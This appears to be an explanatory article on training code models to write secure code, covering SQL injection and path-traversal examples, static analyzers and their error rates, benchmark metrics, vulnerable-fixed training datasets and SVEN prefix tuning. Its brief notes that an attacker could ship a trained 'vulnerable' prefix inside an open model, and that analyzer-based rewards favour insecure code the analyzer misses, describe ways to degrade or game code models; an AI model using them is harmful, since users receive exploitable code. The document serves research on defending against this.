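# Training code models to write secure code with vulnerability data and static-analyzer rewards

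## Insecure code from language models and how it is measured

Secure code generation means getting a language model to write programs that do what the user asked and contain no vulnerabilities. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone who controls part of a program's input make the program do things its owner never intended. Language models often write vulnerable code, and since about 2023 researchers have been trying to train them not to. They train models on past security fixes, which pair vulnerable code with its repaired version, and on warnings from *static analyzers*, tools that look for flaws in code without running it. Whether a method appears to work depends a good deal on how researchers measure success, and much of the early work used measures that overstated the results.

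### One flaw, two versions

One of the tasks that Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, set for code models is a web page for leaving a mailing list. The program receives an email address from the visitor's browser and has to delete that address from a table of users. Databases take their orders in a language called SQL, and the shortest way to write the order in Python is to glue strings together:

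```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

For `ann@example.com` this deletes Ann. But nothing forces a visitor to send an address. If the visitor sends `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x closes the string early, and the database receives this:

```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is true of every row, so the order now covers the whole table. The repaired version keeps the order and the data apart:

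```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder in what programmers call a parameterized query. The database parses the command before filling in the value, so whatever the visitor typed never becomes part of the command. Both versions pass the obvious test, which sends one address and checks that its row is gone, and only a test that sends hostile input can distinguish them.

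The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, and CWE-78 is the equivalent injection into operating system commands. CWE-22 is path traversal, where a file name like `../../etc/passwd` gives access to files outside the directory that the program was meant to serve. CWE-787 is a write past the end of a block of memory. A separate catalogue, CVE, lists individual flaws in specific products. Benchmarks for code models often report how many CWEs they cover, but this count is at best a rough guide to their breadth, since some entries are narrow and others, such as CWE-20 (improper input validation), cover a wide range of flaws.

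### Why models write it

A code model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in human-written source code. The training loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token the human author chose, whether the author was writing a concatenated SQL query or a parameterized one. If enough old tutorials and repositories concatenate their queries, the model becomes likely to do the same. As Fu and colleagues put it, the models have learned vulnerable patterns from humans. The loss doesn't measure what happens when the program runs, including when an attacker runs it.

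Models sometimes copy vulnerable code verbatim. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed code from real projects with known vulnerabilities and asked coding agents (models that read files, run commands and edit a project on their own) to rewrite it. Their security experts then audited 20 failed attempts for each of six models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 had the most verbatim replays of the six. In one task, from the image library libheif, five models wrote a routine that handles an empty list of references. GPT-5.6-Sol's version followed the structure of the original, which takes the first element without checking that there is one, and the program crashed on every malformed image. The audit covered only failures, so it does not measure how common such copying is overall.

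Later training does not necessarily fix this. Labs now train agents heavily to pass functional tests, which cannot distinguish between the two versions above. Wu and colleagues suggest that this focus could partly explain why agents secure code only where careful coding happens to make it secure. That seems plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

<!-- Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The idea is plausible, but they ran no experiment on it." -->

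In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, complete 89 programming scenarios, which produced 1,689 programs. Using CodeQL and manual inspection, they judged about 40% of the programs vulnerable. They had chosen scenarios that each invite a known weakness, so the figure does not measure how much of Copilot's overall output was exploitable. People still quote it, although the model tested is long obsolete.

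### How a static analyzer reaches a finding

A *finding* is one warning from a static analyzer, for a specific rule at a specific line of a file. Researchers use findings to grade generated code and, in some training methods, to compute the reward.

GitHub's CodeQL first turns a program into a database of its functions, calls, variables and the paths values take between them. Each analysis is a query over that database. The query for SQL injection lists *sources*, where outside data enters; *sinks*, where that data can do harm; and *sanitizers*, which make it harmless. On the mailing-list page, the source is the call that reads the visitor's address, and the sink is the text of the SQL statement. CodeQL follows the address into a variable, through the concatenation and into the statement, and reports a finding. In the repaired version, the program passes the address separately as a parameter,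 so it never reaches the sink.

Semgrep mainly uses patterns that look like code with placeholders. A rule such as `$DB.execute("..." + $X)` matches any call of that form, whatever the variable names and spacing. Semgrep is fast and does not require building the project. Bandit, which covers only Python, parses each file into a syntax tree and runs a fixed set of checks on the nodes. One check flags strings that resemble SQL queries and are built by concatenation or formatting.

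All of these tools produce both false positives and false negatives. Bandit flags `"DELETE FROM " + TABLE` even if `TABLE` is a constant that users cannot change. CodeQL avoids that mistake because a constant is not a source, but it can flag an address that the project's own validation function has already cleaned if the query does not list that function as a sanitizer. The Semgrep pattern above misses a vulnerable query if the code builds it on one line and executes it on the next. CodeQL loses track of data that passes through a library its models do not cover. Some weaknesses also have no recognizable code pattern. For example, a page that shows one customer's invoice to another lacks an access check, but the need for that check comes only from the owner's policy.

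Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, compared CodeQL's findings with labels from CWEval, a benchmark whose security tests run the program, on code from three GPT-5-series models. CodeQL missed 66.4% of the insecure cases and flagged 18.0% of the secure ones, for an overall accuracy of 56.7%. Some of those false alarms may be real flaws, because each label concerns one tested input while CodeQL examines the whole program, but this difference explains the misses less easily.

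At those error rates, if 50 of 100 programs were vulnerable, CodeQL would flag no vulnerabilities in about 33 of the vulnerable programs and 41 of the safe ones. A researcher would therefore report that 74% of the programs are secure when only 50% are.

### Security rate, pass@k and joint rate

The *security rate* is the share of valid generated programs that a checker marks as free of the targeted weakness. *DeepGuard* (2026), a paper on a training method of that name, gives the usual definition, which goes back to He and Vechev (2023), as the number of secure programs divided by the number of unique programs that compile. A program that compiles therefore counts as valid even if it doesn't do what it was meant to do.

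For functional correctness the standard metric is pass@k. A model writes *n* programs for a task, and *c* of them pass every unit test. Draw *k* of the *n* at random; pass@k is the chance that at least one of the drawn programs passes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* draws fail, and researchers average the result over tasks. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c/n*. The *joint rate* is the share of all generated programs that are both secure and functionally correct. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) computes it with the same formula, with *c* as the number of programs that pass both the unit tests and the CodeQL check. Papers report versions of the joint rate as secure-pass@1, Func-Sec@1 or Effective Safety Rate.

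Suppose a model writes 100 completions for one task. Eighty of them compile, and no two of those are the same. CodeQL finds no vulnerability of the targeted kind in 72 of the 80. Forty completions pass the unit tests, and 34 pass both the unit tests and the CodeQL check.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| pass@1 | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Joint rate | 34 / 100 | 34% |
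| Security among working programs | 34 / 40 | 85% |

Of the 72 programs that CodeQL cleared, 38 do not work. The security rate excludes the 20 programs that failed to compile, so a model can raise its rate by writing risky programs that don't compile instead of ones that do. In practice, Fu and colleagues measured a security rate of 71.91% and a joint rate of 29.14% for a security-trained model.

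The last row of the table, the percentage of working programs that are secure, is useful for diagnosis but has the same flaw. It rises when a method breaks programs that worked but were vulnerable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field with its own experiments, found one prompting-stage method that did roughly this. The method had the best security among working programs of any in its class, often because it broke code that had worked before, and the joint rate did not change significantly for either model.

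The joint rate also depends on *k*, so comparing two papers requires checking which *k* each one used. If 34 of 100 programs are both correct and secure, the joint rate is 34% for one try, 88% for five and nearly 99% for ten. Ten tries make sense for functional correctness, since a developer can run the tests and keep the program that passes. For security, the developer usually has no such test and cannot tell which of the ten to keep. When *k* is above 1, the same program must be both correct and secure. Otherwise, as *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out, a method may get credit for one completion that works and a different one that is safe.

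### What the common benchmarks contain

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short Python functions for a model to complete from descriptions, with unit tests to check the results. It does not measure security, but researchers use it to check whether security training has damaged a model's ordinary programming ability. A good score does not show that the model's secure programs work.

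Meta's CyberSecEval scans each completion with its Insecure Code Detector. *SEEK* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of outputs in which the detector finds no insecure practice. According to *CAT-RAG* (2026), the detector uses Semgrep and Weggli, a pattern searcher for C and C++. A completion passes if it triggers no rule, even if it does nothing useful.

CodeGuard+, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, attempts to measure security and functional correctness together. It has 91 prompts across 34 CWEs in C, C++ and Python, most of them revised so that unit tests can check the result. For the mailing-list task, they specified that "unsubscribe" means deleting a database entry and replaced the database library with one that runs from a local file. Papers that use CodeGuard+ still rely on CodeQL to assess security.

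CWEval runs generated code to test it instead of using a static analyzer. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task is about ten lines of code and has both functional and security tests. A path-traversal test, for example, creates real files, runs the generated code and checks what it returns. These tests only catch flaws that their inputs trigger.

### Current rates

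The most demanding test of 2026 models comes from Wu and colleagues, who published in October. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and made three tasks from each: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a source tree. The specifications described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack against the running program. Each model got one attempt per task. The researchers also reran four models with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

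| Model | Functional | Joint rate | Joint rate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

The typical failure is therefore a program that works but is open to attack. The reminder helps three of the four models a lot, so part of the gap comes from what the models attend to by default rather than what they are able to write. Even with the reminder, the code for more than half of the tasks is still insecure.

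The type of weakness matters more than the choice of model. Across all six models combined, the joint rate is 34.3% for memory safety and 19.4% for SQL injection, which has a well-known one-line fix. It is only 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose, and 0.7% for information exposure. A bounds check is part of writing a loop correctly, whereas the addresses a server should refuse to fetch are a matter of policy, which the specification did not state.

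These figures do not measure the share of everyday code that is safe, because Wu and colleagues favoured hard cases when selecting the public vulnerabilities, with fixes spread over more files and larger repositories, and every task has a known trap. The same generation of models does far better on easier tasks. Le and colleagues report a joint rate of 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on CWEval's Python tasks, though only 26.3% on its Go tasks.

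In contrast to that 84%, the same model scored 14.5% when it ran in Claude Code on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which also tests Python. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in low scores, but it built the benchmark on SusVibes, an academic benchmark from Carnegie Mellon. The Endor Labs benchmark has 200 tasks from 108 open-source projects, and the agent has to work inside the real codebase. The highest joint rate on the leaderboard was 24.0% in the June 2026 copy.

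In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) reports newer September results from the same company: 36.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.4% for Claude Opus 5. His instructions ask the agent to follow security best practices, so these results are not directly comparable with the main column of the table above. He also excludes successes in which the agent recovered the known fix from the project's history, the web or its own training data, which removed 17 confirmed cases for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus 5. Models evidently reproduce the flaw from memory in some projects and the patch in others.

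### How training can change the output

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the model's original training on chosen examples. Researchers collect programs that they believe to be secure, often the repaired half of a *vulnerable-fixed pair* (two versions of the same code, before and after a security repair), and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The plain form of this method doesn't show the model what code to avoid. *Prefix tuning* is a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input.

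*Preference training* uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A vulnerable-fixed pair fits this format with almost no changes, and training then also uses the vulnerable version, as a counterexample.

*Reinforcement learning* does not require example solutions. The model writes its own programs, a scorer grades each one, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a set of unit tests, a static analyzer, a trained detector or an attack that runs against the program. Its score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the real goal that matches it only in part. For example, if an analyzer misses two thirds of the insecure programs, training will reward the model for writing the ones it misses.

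## Where pairs of vulnerable and fixed code come from

Most of these training methods need pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and researchers first looked for them in the public history of open-source projects. Programmers save each change as a *commit*, which records the lines they removed, the lines they added and their short explanation of the change. When a commit repairs a vulnerability, a researcher can label the code before it vulnerable and the code after it secure without reading either version.

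He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained their method, SVEN, on pairs like this one, from a Python function that turns stored text into part of a web page:

```diff
- content = await self.content
+ content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

If a stranger can write the stored text, it may contain a script, which a visitor's browser would run with the old version. This vulnerability is called cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The call to `escape` replaces characters that mark up a web page, such as `<`, with codes that the browser displays as text. The two versions of the function are otherwise identical.

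### Why the label is often wrong

The labelling shortcut works only if the commit fixed a vulnerability and every function it touched was part of the fix. Few commits meet both conditions. He and Vechev looked for training data in three existing collections and found that neither condition reliably held. CrossVul and Big-Vul collect commits that fixed flaws listed in CVE records. VUDENC collects Python commits found by searching GitHub commit messages for keywords.

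The VUDENC dataset labels one commit as a path traversal fix because its message contains the words "path" and "fix", but the programmer only changed a directory name in a list. Both versions are equally safe, so training a model on them as a pair teaches it that one directory name is more secure than another.

CVE records are better evidence of a fix, but they don't identify which of the changed lines made it. For example, a commit to the YARA project that appears in both CrossVul and Big-Vul fixes a real vulnerability and also refactors a function (reorganizes its code with no intended change in behavior). A dataset that includes every function the commit changed will also include the refactored one, with its old version labeled vulnerable.

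A correctly labeled fix can also be of little use for training. Another commit in both collections fixes an out-of-bounds read in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic. The fix calls `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, which only tcpdump uses. Any C program can check that data is there before reading it, but the training loss is computed on tokens, and a model that learns to produce this name will write code that doesn't compile in other programs.

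Even a careful reader of commits cannot always tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. For the old version of the web-page function above, the answer depends on who can write the stored text, which is decided elsewhere in the project. The label "secure" is also limited, because the commit shows at most that one flaw was removed.

### SVEN's hand-picked pairs

He and Vechev dealt with this by reading the commits themselves. They kept 803 pairs, each with two versions of one function, covering nine CWEs. They chose CWEs that were on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, had more than 40 usable fixes, and already had an automated security test. The last condition was practical, but it limits the data to the kinds of flaw that the researchers could later grade by machine.

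The set is also uneven across weaknesses and languages. Of its 803 pairs, 380 are in Python and 423 are in C or C++, and several weaknesses appear in only one of these two groups. SQL injection accounts for 204 pairs, in functions that average 18 lines. All of them are in Python, so the training data includes no examples of safe database queries in other languages. Out-of-bounds writes account for 56 pairs, all in C or C++, in functions that average 199 lines.

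To test whether selecting pairs by reading them had helped, He and Vechev trained a second version of SVEN on all 15,207 pairs of functions that the source commits changed, including the 803 good ones. They used the same 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model and the same training settings. Training took about 19 times as long, and the resulting model wrote less secure code and solved fewer of the ordinary programming problems in HumanEval.

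Taken together, roughly 95% of what the shortcut collects therefore did more harm than good. The drop in ordinary programming ability also makes sense, because if half the "fixes" are really feature changes and tidying, the model learns to change code for reasons unrelated to security. Still, this is one experiment on one small model, with settings chosen for the small dataset, and SVEN trains only a tiny prefix. The experiment doesn't separate the harm done by false labels from the harm done by refactoring or by fixes that make sense only in one project. It also doesn't show that training the whole model on this data would do as much harm.

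### SafeCoder's filter

Reading commits by hand doesn't scale to many languages. In 2024 the same ETH Zurich laboratory tried to replace most of this manual work with CodeQL. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method that uses the resulting dataset.

They started with a quick search of commit messages for a list of keywords for each CWE, much as VUDENC's makers had, but used matches only to select commits for further checks. They also discarded commits that changed more than two files or 40 lines, since large commits tend to mix a fix with other work. They then ran CodeQL on the whole repository before and after each remaining commit. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL reported at least one finding of a given type before and none of that type after. A commit that only renames a directory fails this test because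 the findings stay the same.

Each pair consists of a function before and after an accepted commit changed it. GPT-4 then wrote a short instruction describing what both versions do, and was prompted to leave out anything about security. With this instruction, the pair can be used to train a chat model, with the fixed version as the good answer and the vulnerable version as the bad answer to the same request.

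| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits | over 145 million |
| After the keyword and size filter | 150,000 |
| CodeQL could analyze the repository | 25,000 |
| Findings of one type disappeared | 1,211 |
| After rebalancing and cleaning | 465 |

That is about one usable sample for every 312,000 commits. Five sixths of the candidates dropped out because CodeQL could not analyze the project, usually due to missing libraries, so the set leans towards software that is easy to analyze. Of the projects it could analyze, only 4.9% passed. Some of the rest were surely not security fixes. Others may have been real fixes of flaws that CodeQL cannot detect, or fixes in a project that had a second flaw of the same type elsewhere. The pipeline discards all of these, which is tolerable for training because losing real fixes makes the set smaller but doesn't add false labels.

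Pairs can also be mislabeled in other ways. CodeQL checks the whole repository, but the label applies to a single function, so if a programmer fixes one function and tidies another in the same small commit, both go into the data as pairs. The 40-line limit reduces the YARA problem but does not eliminate it. A finding can also disappear without a fix, if the programmer deleted the feature or moved the data through a library that CodeQL cannot follow.

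Finally, He and colleagues manually removed a few samples that CodeQL had probably misjudged, reduced the number of samples for the most common weaknesses, and added ten null-pointer examples because those from GitHub were too similar. The finished 465 samples cover 23 CWEs and six languages: 146 in Python, 113 in JavaScript, 82 in Ruby, 53 in C or C++, 45 in Go and 26 in Java. Cross-site scripting has 76 samples, but five of the CWEs have three or fewer, including CWE-732 (wrong permissions on a resource), which has one.

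For training, He and colleagues combined these 465 samples with SVEN's pairs, which gave 1,268 samples across 25 CWEs. Leaving the new data out lowered the security rate from 92.1% to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B, a small code model, and from 90.9% to 69.2% for Phi-2. But they included 42 of the 60 test scenarios to cover every combination of weakness and language in the new data, so the comparison mainly shows that a model does better on a weakness once it has seen examples of it.

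### Letting a model write both halves

When real fixes are scarce, researchers can use a language model to generate the vulnerable program, the fixed one or both, in any quantity and for whichever CWE they choose. They also don't have to separate the fix from unrelated refactoring. But no programmer who knew the project has decided that the code needed repair, so the label has to come from another source.

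In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) built pairs using an analyzer, which *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) identifies as CodeQL. Several models write code, CodeQL checks it for vulnerabilities of a chosen type, and a stronger model uses the report to repair the program. The flagged program and its repair become a pair.

HexaCoder's pairs also include the libraries that the repair needs. SVEN's samples are single functions, so they include the call to `markupsafe` but not the line that imports it. HexaCoder models write the list of libraries first and then the program, so they can import the safe tool before they need it. In the best case across four models and three benchmarks, Hajipour and colleagues report 85% fewer vulnerable programs than with the methods they compared against.

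Models don't always succeed in fixing vulnerable code, though. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) tested models on repairing short pieces of vulnerable code, and 77% of the repairs succeeded. A repair counted as successful only if the insecure pattern was gone and a secure one had replaced it. Requiring the secure pattern catches a model that removes a call to the outdated hash function MD5 but then stores the password as plain text, which a scanner that looks only for the insecure pattern would miss.

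ProSec builds its pairs from the output of the model that will be trained. It uses a language model to invent programming tasks that don't ask for insecure code but are likely to elicit a given CWE. The target model attempts each task several times, a static analyzer identifies the vulnerable attempts, and the model also generates fixes for them. The advantage is that the vulnerable half of each pair is a mistake this model makes, whereas a five-year-old commit may contain one it no longer makes. ProSec also samples the model's normal code to limit the damage that preference training does to its general ability. Reinforcement learning can use such tasks without fixed code, and *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a way to make them from vulnerability-detection datasets.

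The largest of these datasets with a published breakdown is DiSCo, from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* by Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025). They noticed that a model asked for "insecure code and a secure version" keeps returning the same few easy flaws. To get more variety, they collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's website and the CodeQL and Bandit manuals, listed 75 Python libraries that often cause problems, and combined the two into 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a task, an insecure program, a secure program, and an explanation of why the first was insecure and the second secure. The final set has 9,987 Python samples covering 431 CWEs.

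GPT-4o's word was not enough. When Saqib and colleagues ran CodeQL and Bandit on the supposedly secure programs, 37.4% of them still contained a reported issue. Sometimes GPT-4o had failed to fix the flaw, and sometimes it had introduced or overlooked another. They gave the findings back to GPT-4o and asked for one revision, which brought the figure down to 12.7%. Then they trained the model StarCoder2 on four versions of the data:

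| Training data | "Secure" programs still flagged | Insecure outputs, SecurityEval | pass@1, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flagged samples removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

SecurityEval is a set of prompts that invite vulnerable code, and HumanEvalX is a version of HumanEval. One revision helps a great deal, but reducing the findings in the data after that does not reliably improve the model. SecurityEval has only 130 samples, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), so the differences among the last three rows of its column are too small to mean much. The fall in pass@1 after three revisions fits what Saqib and colleagues saw when they read the data. GPT-4o produced over-engineered programs when it was repeatedly told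 that its code had issues, and the model trained on them did worse at ordinary tasks.

The 12.7% figure is a count of findings, so it doesn't establish that the secure label is correct or that both programs in a pair do the same thing. CodeQL and Bandit cannot check many of the 431 weaknesses in any depth, and the secure label for those still depends largely on GPT-4o. The pipeline also doesn't run the programs. Saqib and colleagues mention that the two programs in a pair sometimes did different things, which means functional edits are a problem here too.

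In *AlquistCoder*, Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) used a written constitution to guide the generation of their training data, which included refusals of malicious requests as well as secure programs.

### When the same analyzer builds the data and grades the result

DiSCo used CodeQL and Bandit both to check its secure programs and to grade the trained models. He and colleagues built SafeCoder's pairs from code changes that made CodeQL's findings disappear, and they also used CodeQL to measure the security rate. Both papers disclose this, and the analyzers were the practical choice at the time, but the scores measure how well the models satisfy the same tools that helped select their training data.

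Suppose an analyzer approves 100 repaired programs, but 20 of the repairs only hid the flaw from the analyzer. For example, the new version might build the same dangerous query inside a helper function that the analyzer cannot follow. A model that learns to imitate these repairs perfectly would score 100% when graded by that analyzer and 80% when tested with real attacks. Bad labels lower the score only if the grader is independent of the analyzer that approved the repairs, so a researcher who uses the same analyzer for both may not notice them.

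This doubt applies to the drop from 30.7% to 11.4% in the DiSCo table. GPT-4o revised the training data to pass two tools' checks, and code from the model trained on it then passed the same checks far more often. Some of the improvement is probably real, since many findings point to real flaws and the standard repair removes both the flaw and the finding. But those numbers don't show how much is real, and the error rates that Le and colleagues measured for CodeQL are high enough that the drop in findings could differ considerably from the drop in actual flaws.

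SVEN is less exposed to analyzer errors because people chose its pairs. CodeQL still graded the tests, and while preparing them, He and Vechev found two errors in its official queries, one that missed a flaw and one that raised a false alarm. They reported both and worked around the false alarm. They could do this because they were closely checking only 18 test scenarios, and it would be impractical to check 10,000 generated pairs the same way.

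Grading with a different analyzer would help with errors peculiar to one tool, but it would help less with flaws that all such tools miss, such as an absent access check. Running the code gives a more reliable label. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark for repairing real Python vulnerabilities, requires each patch to pass a functional test and an exploit test, which attacks the program. CodeSecEval, the benchmark in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, has secure and insecure implementations of 255 Python tasks and tests that run them.

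Checking pairs this way would rule out the renamed directory, the plain-text password and the repair that breaks the program, at least where the tests cover the relevant behaviour. But it takes a lot of work, because someone has to write a working attack for each pair. CodeSecEval has 255 tasks covering 77 CWEs, while DiSCo has 9,987 samples covering 431 CWEs.

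## Prefix tuning for secure output

SVEN was the first method to train a model on vulnerable-fixed pairs so that a user could control the security of its code. He and Vechev had only 803 pairs, and changing billions of weights with so little data is risky and takes a lot of compute. They therefore used prefix tuning to train two prefixes, *secure* and *vulnerable*, and the user chooses which one to apply.

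### How the prefix enters the model

These code models are transformers, which process a program token by token. At each layer, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. For the current token, it also computes a *query*, compares it with the stored keys, and averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. Through this operation, called attention, earlier text affects what the model writes next.

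Normally the store is empty when the model starts reading. SVEN puts *N* trained entries in it first. At one layer, the result of attention for token *t* is then

$$a_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, v^{\text{prefix}}_j + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta_i\, v_i$$

where the *v* terms are values, and the weights α and β depend on how well the query matches each key and add up to 1. The model's own parameters stay frozen. But the prefix takes a share of the attention at every layer, so it shifts the numbers the model computes for the prompt and for each new token, and through them the probabilities of what comes next.

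Like a prefix, a written instruction adds entries to the model's key-value cache, but only ones that real words can produce. Training can set a prefix's entries to any values, so a prefix is strictly more expressive than text of the same length.

For CodeGen-2.7B, the model on which SVEN did best, the prefix is eight positions long and adds 0.094% to the parameter count. Training it took about an hour and less than 40 GB of GPU memory. The user then loads the secure prefix and can discard the other, and unloading the prefix restores the original model exactly. The drawback is that the same eight positions precede every prompt, whether the task is a database query or a C buffer. He and Vechev suggest making the prefix depend on the prompt.

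Training requires the vulnerable prefix, which can also be used to test how far someone could degrade a model. He and Vechev point out that an attacker could build it into an open model and redistribute the result.

### Three losses on one fix

The cross-site scripting fix from the previous section shows how training works. It changed one line:

```python
content = await self.content                     # vulnerable
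content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)  # fixed
```

The function's last line, which is the same in both versions, converts the text from Markdown, a simple formatting notation, into HTML and returns it. Only the changed line affects security, so He and Vechev give each program a *token mask*, a list *m* with 1 for every token that counts as changed and 0 for every other token. Two of the losses apply where the mask is 1, and the third applies where it is 0.

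The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, restricted to the changed tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

Here *x* is the program, *h* stands for the stored entries so far, and *c* is the program's label, which selects the prefix. The loss falls as the secure prefix makes `markupsafe.escape(` more likely after `content =` in the fixed version, and as the vulnerable prefix makes the old line more likely in the vulnerable version.

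The second is a contrastive loss, which compares the two prefixes on the same token. The symbol ¬*c* means the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

Suppose `markupsafe` is a single token, and that after `content =` it has probability 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable one. The fraction is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. If training lowers the probability under the vulnerable prefix to 0.05, the loss drops to 0.08. On the vulnerable version of the function, the prefixes swap roles, so this term also trains the secure prefix to give the old line a lower probability.

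The contrastive loss would not be enough alone, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 also give a loss of 0.29, although a model with those probabilities would almost never write the call. The first loss is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 5.1 at 0.006, so minimizing it raises the probability itself.

The third loss is meant to protect the model's ordinary programming ability. On unchanged tokens, it measures how far the prefix has moved the model's predictions from those it makes without a prefix:

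$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t} (1-m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P(x \mid h_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(x \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over every possible next token *x*, and it is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. Any shift in the model's predictions on the function's `return` line adds to the loss.

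The full loss for CodeGen-2.7B is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 4.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + 1.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Comparing the two versions character by character gives the most precise mask. On the fixed version, it marks just `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket. But because this fix only adds characters, the vulnerable version's mask would be all zeros, and the first two losses would ignore that version. He and Vechev therefore use character masks for fixed programs and line masks for vulnerable ones, which marks the whole of `content = await self.content` as vulnerable.

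The line mask is a bit crude. The tokens `content =` and the text before them are the same in both versions. In the fixed version, the KL loss keeps the secure prefix close to the original model on these tokens, while in the vulnerable version the contrastive loss lowers their probability. The two losses never apply to the same tokens within one program, but they can conflict across a pair. The experiments suggest that this does less harm than having no vulnerable examples for fixes of this kind.

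None of the three losses depends on running the code. This fix may break Markdown quotations, which start with `>` at the beginning of a line, because `escape` replaces that character before the Markdown converter runs. A prefix that reproduces the fix perfectly would also reproduce that side effect. He and Vechev acknowledge that the KL loss is "only an indirect proxy" for functional correctness and suggest rewards from unit tests as future work.

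### Results on 18 scenarios

He and Vechev measured security with 18 short programming scenarios, mostly adapted from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study, that covered the same nine CWEs as the training data. They used six more scenarios for development. The model wrote 25 completions for each test scenario at a sampling temperature of 0.4 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token). He and Vechev removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile, then checked the rest with a CodeQL query for the targeted weakness. They repeated the whole process with ten random seeds.

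CodeGen-2.7B had a security rate of 59.1% without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. The secure prefix also brought the 350-million and 6.1-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen above 85%. This is a large effect for such a small add-on, and it is more convincing because the same training procedure could both raise and lower the rate.

The average hides a lot of variation, which shows up in the counts of secure and valid programs:

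| Scenario | No prefix | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an email address from a database (SQL injection) | 66% | 100% |
| Get a user's details with a system command (command injection) | 8% | 94% |
| Set up a web template engine (cross-site scripting) | 13% | 98% |
| Format decimal numbers as text in C (out-of-bounds write) | 34% | 79% |
| Allocate a structure in C and set a field (null pointer) | 0% | 48% |
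| Save data to a buffer and a file in C (use after free) | 91% | 80% |

The four scenarios for command injection and cross-site scripting account for more than half of the average gain. Both weaknesses have a short standard fix, such as passing a command's arguments as a list or calling `escape`. Three other scenarios were already at or near 100% without a prefix, so they had little or no room to improve.

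When asked to read a file from a safe directory, the original model often joins the directory to whatever filename the visitor sent. With the secure prefix, it almost always calls `safe_join`, which raises an error if the path leads outside the directory. When asked to return an element of a three-item array, the original model often checks only that the index is below 3. With the prefix, it nearly always also checks that the index isn't negative.

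Each average is also based on fewer usable programs than the 4,500 completions generated. In one of the array scenarios, removing duplicates and failures left about 4.5 programs out of every 25, yet that scenario has the same weight as any other. CodeQL checked each program for only one weakness, so a program that passed the SQL injection query could have contained another flaw.

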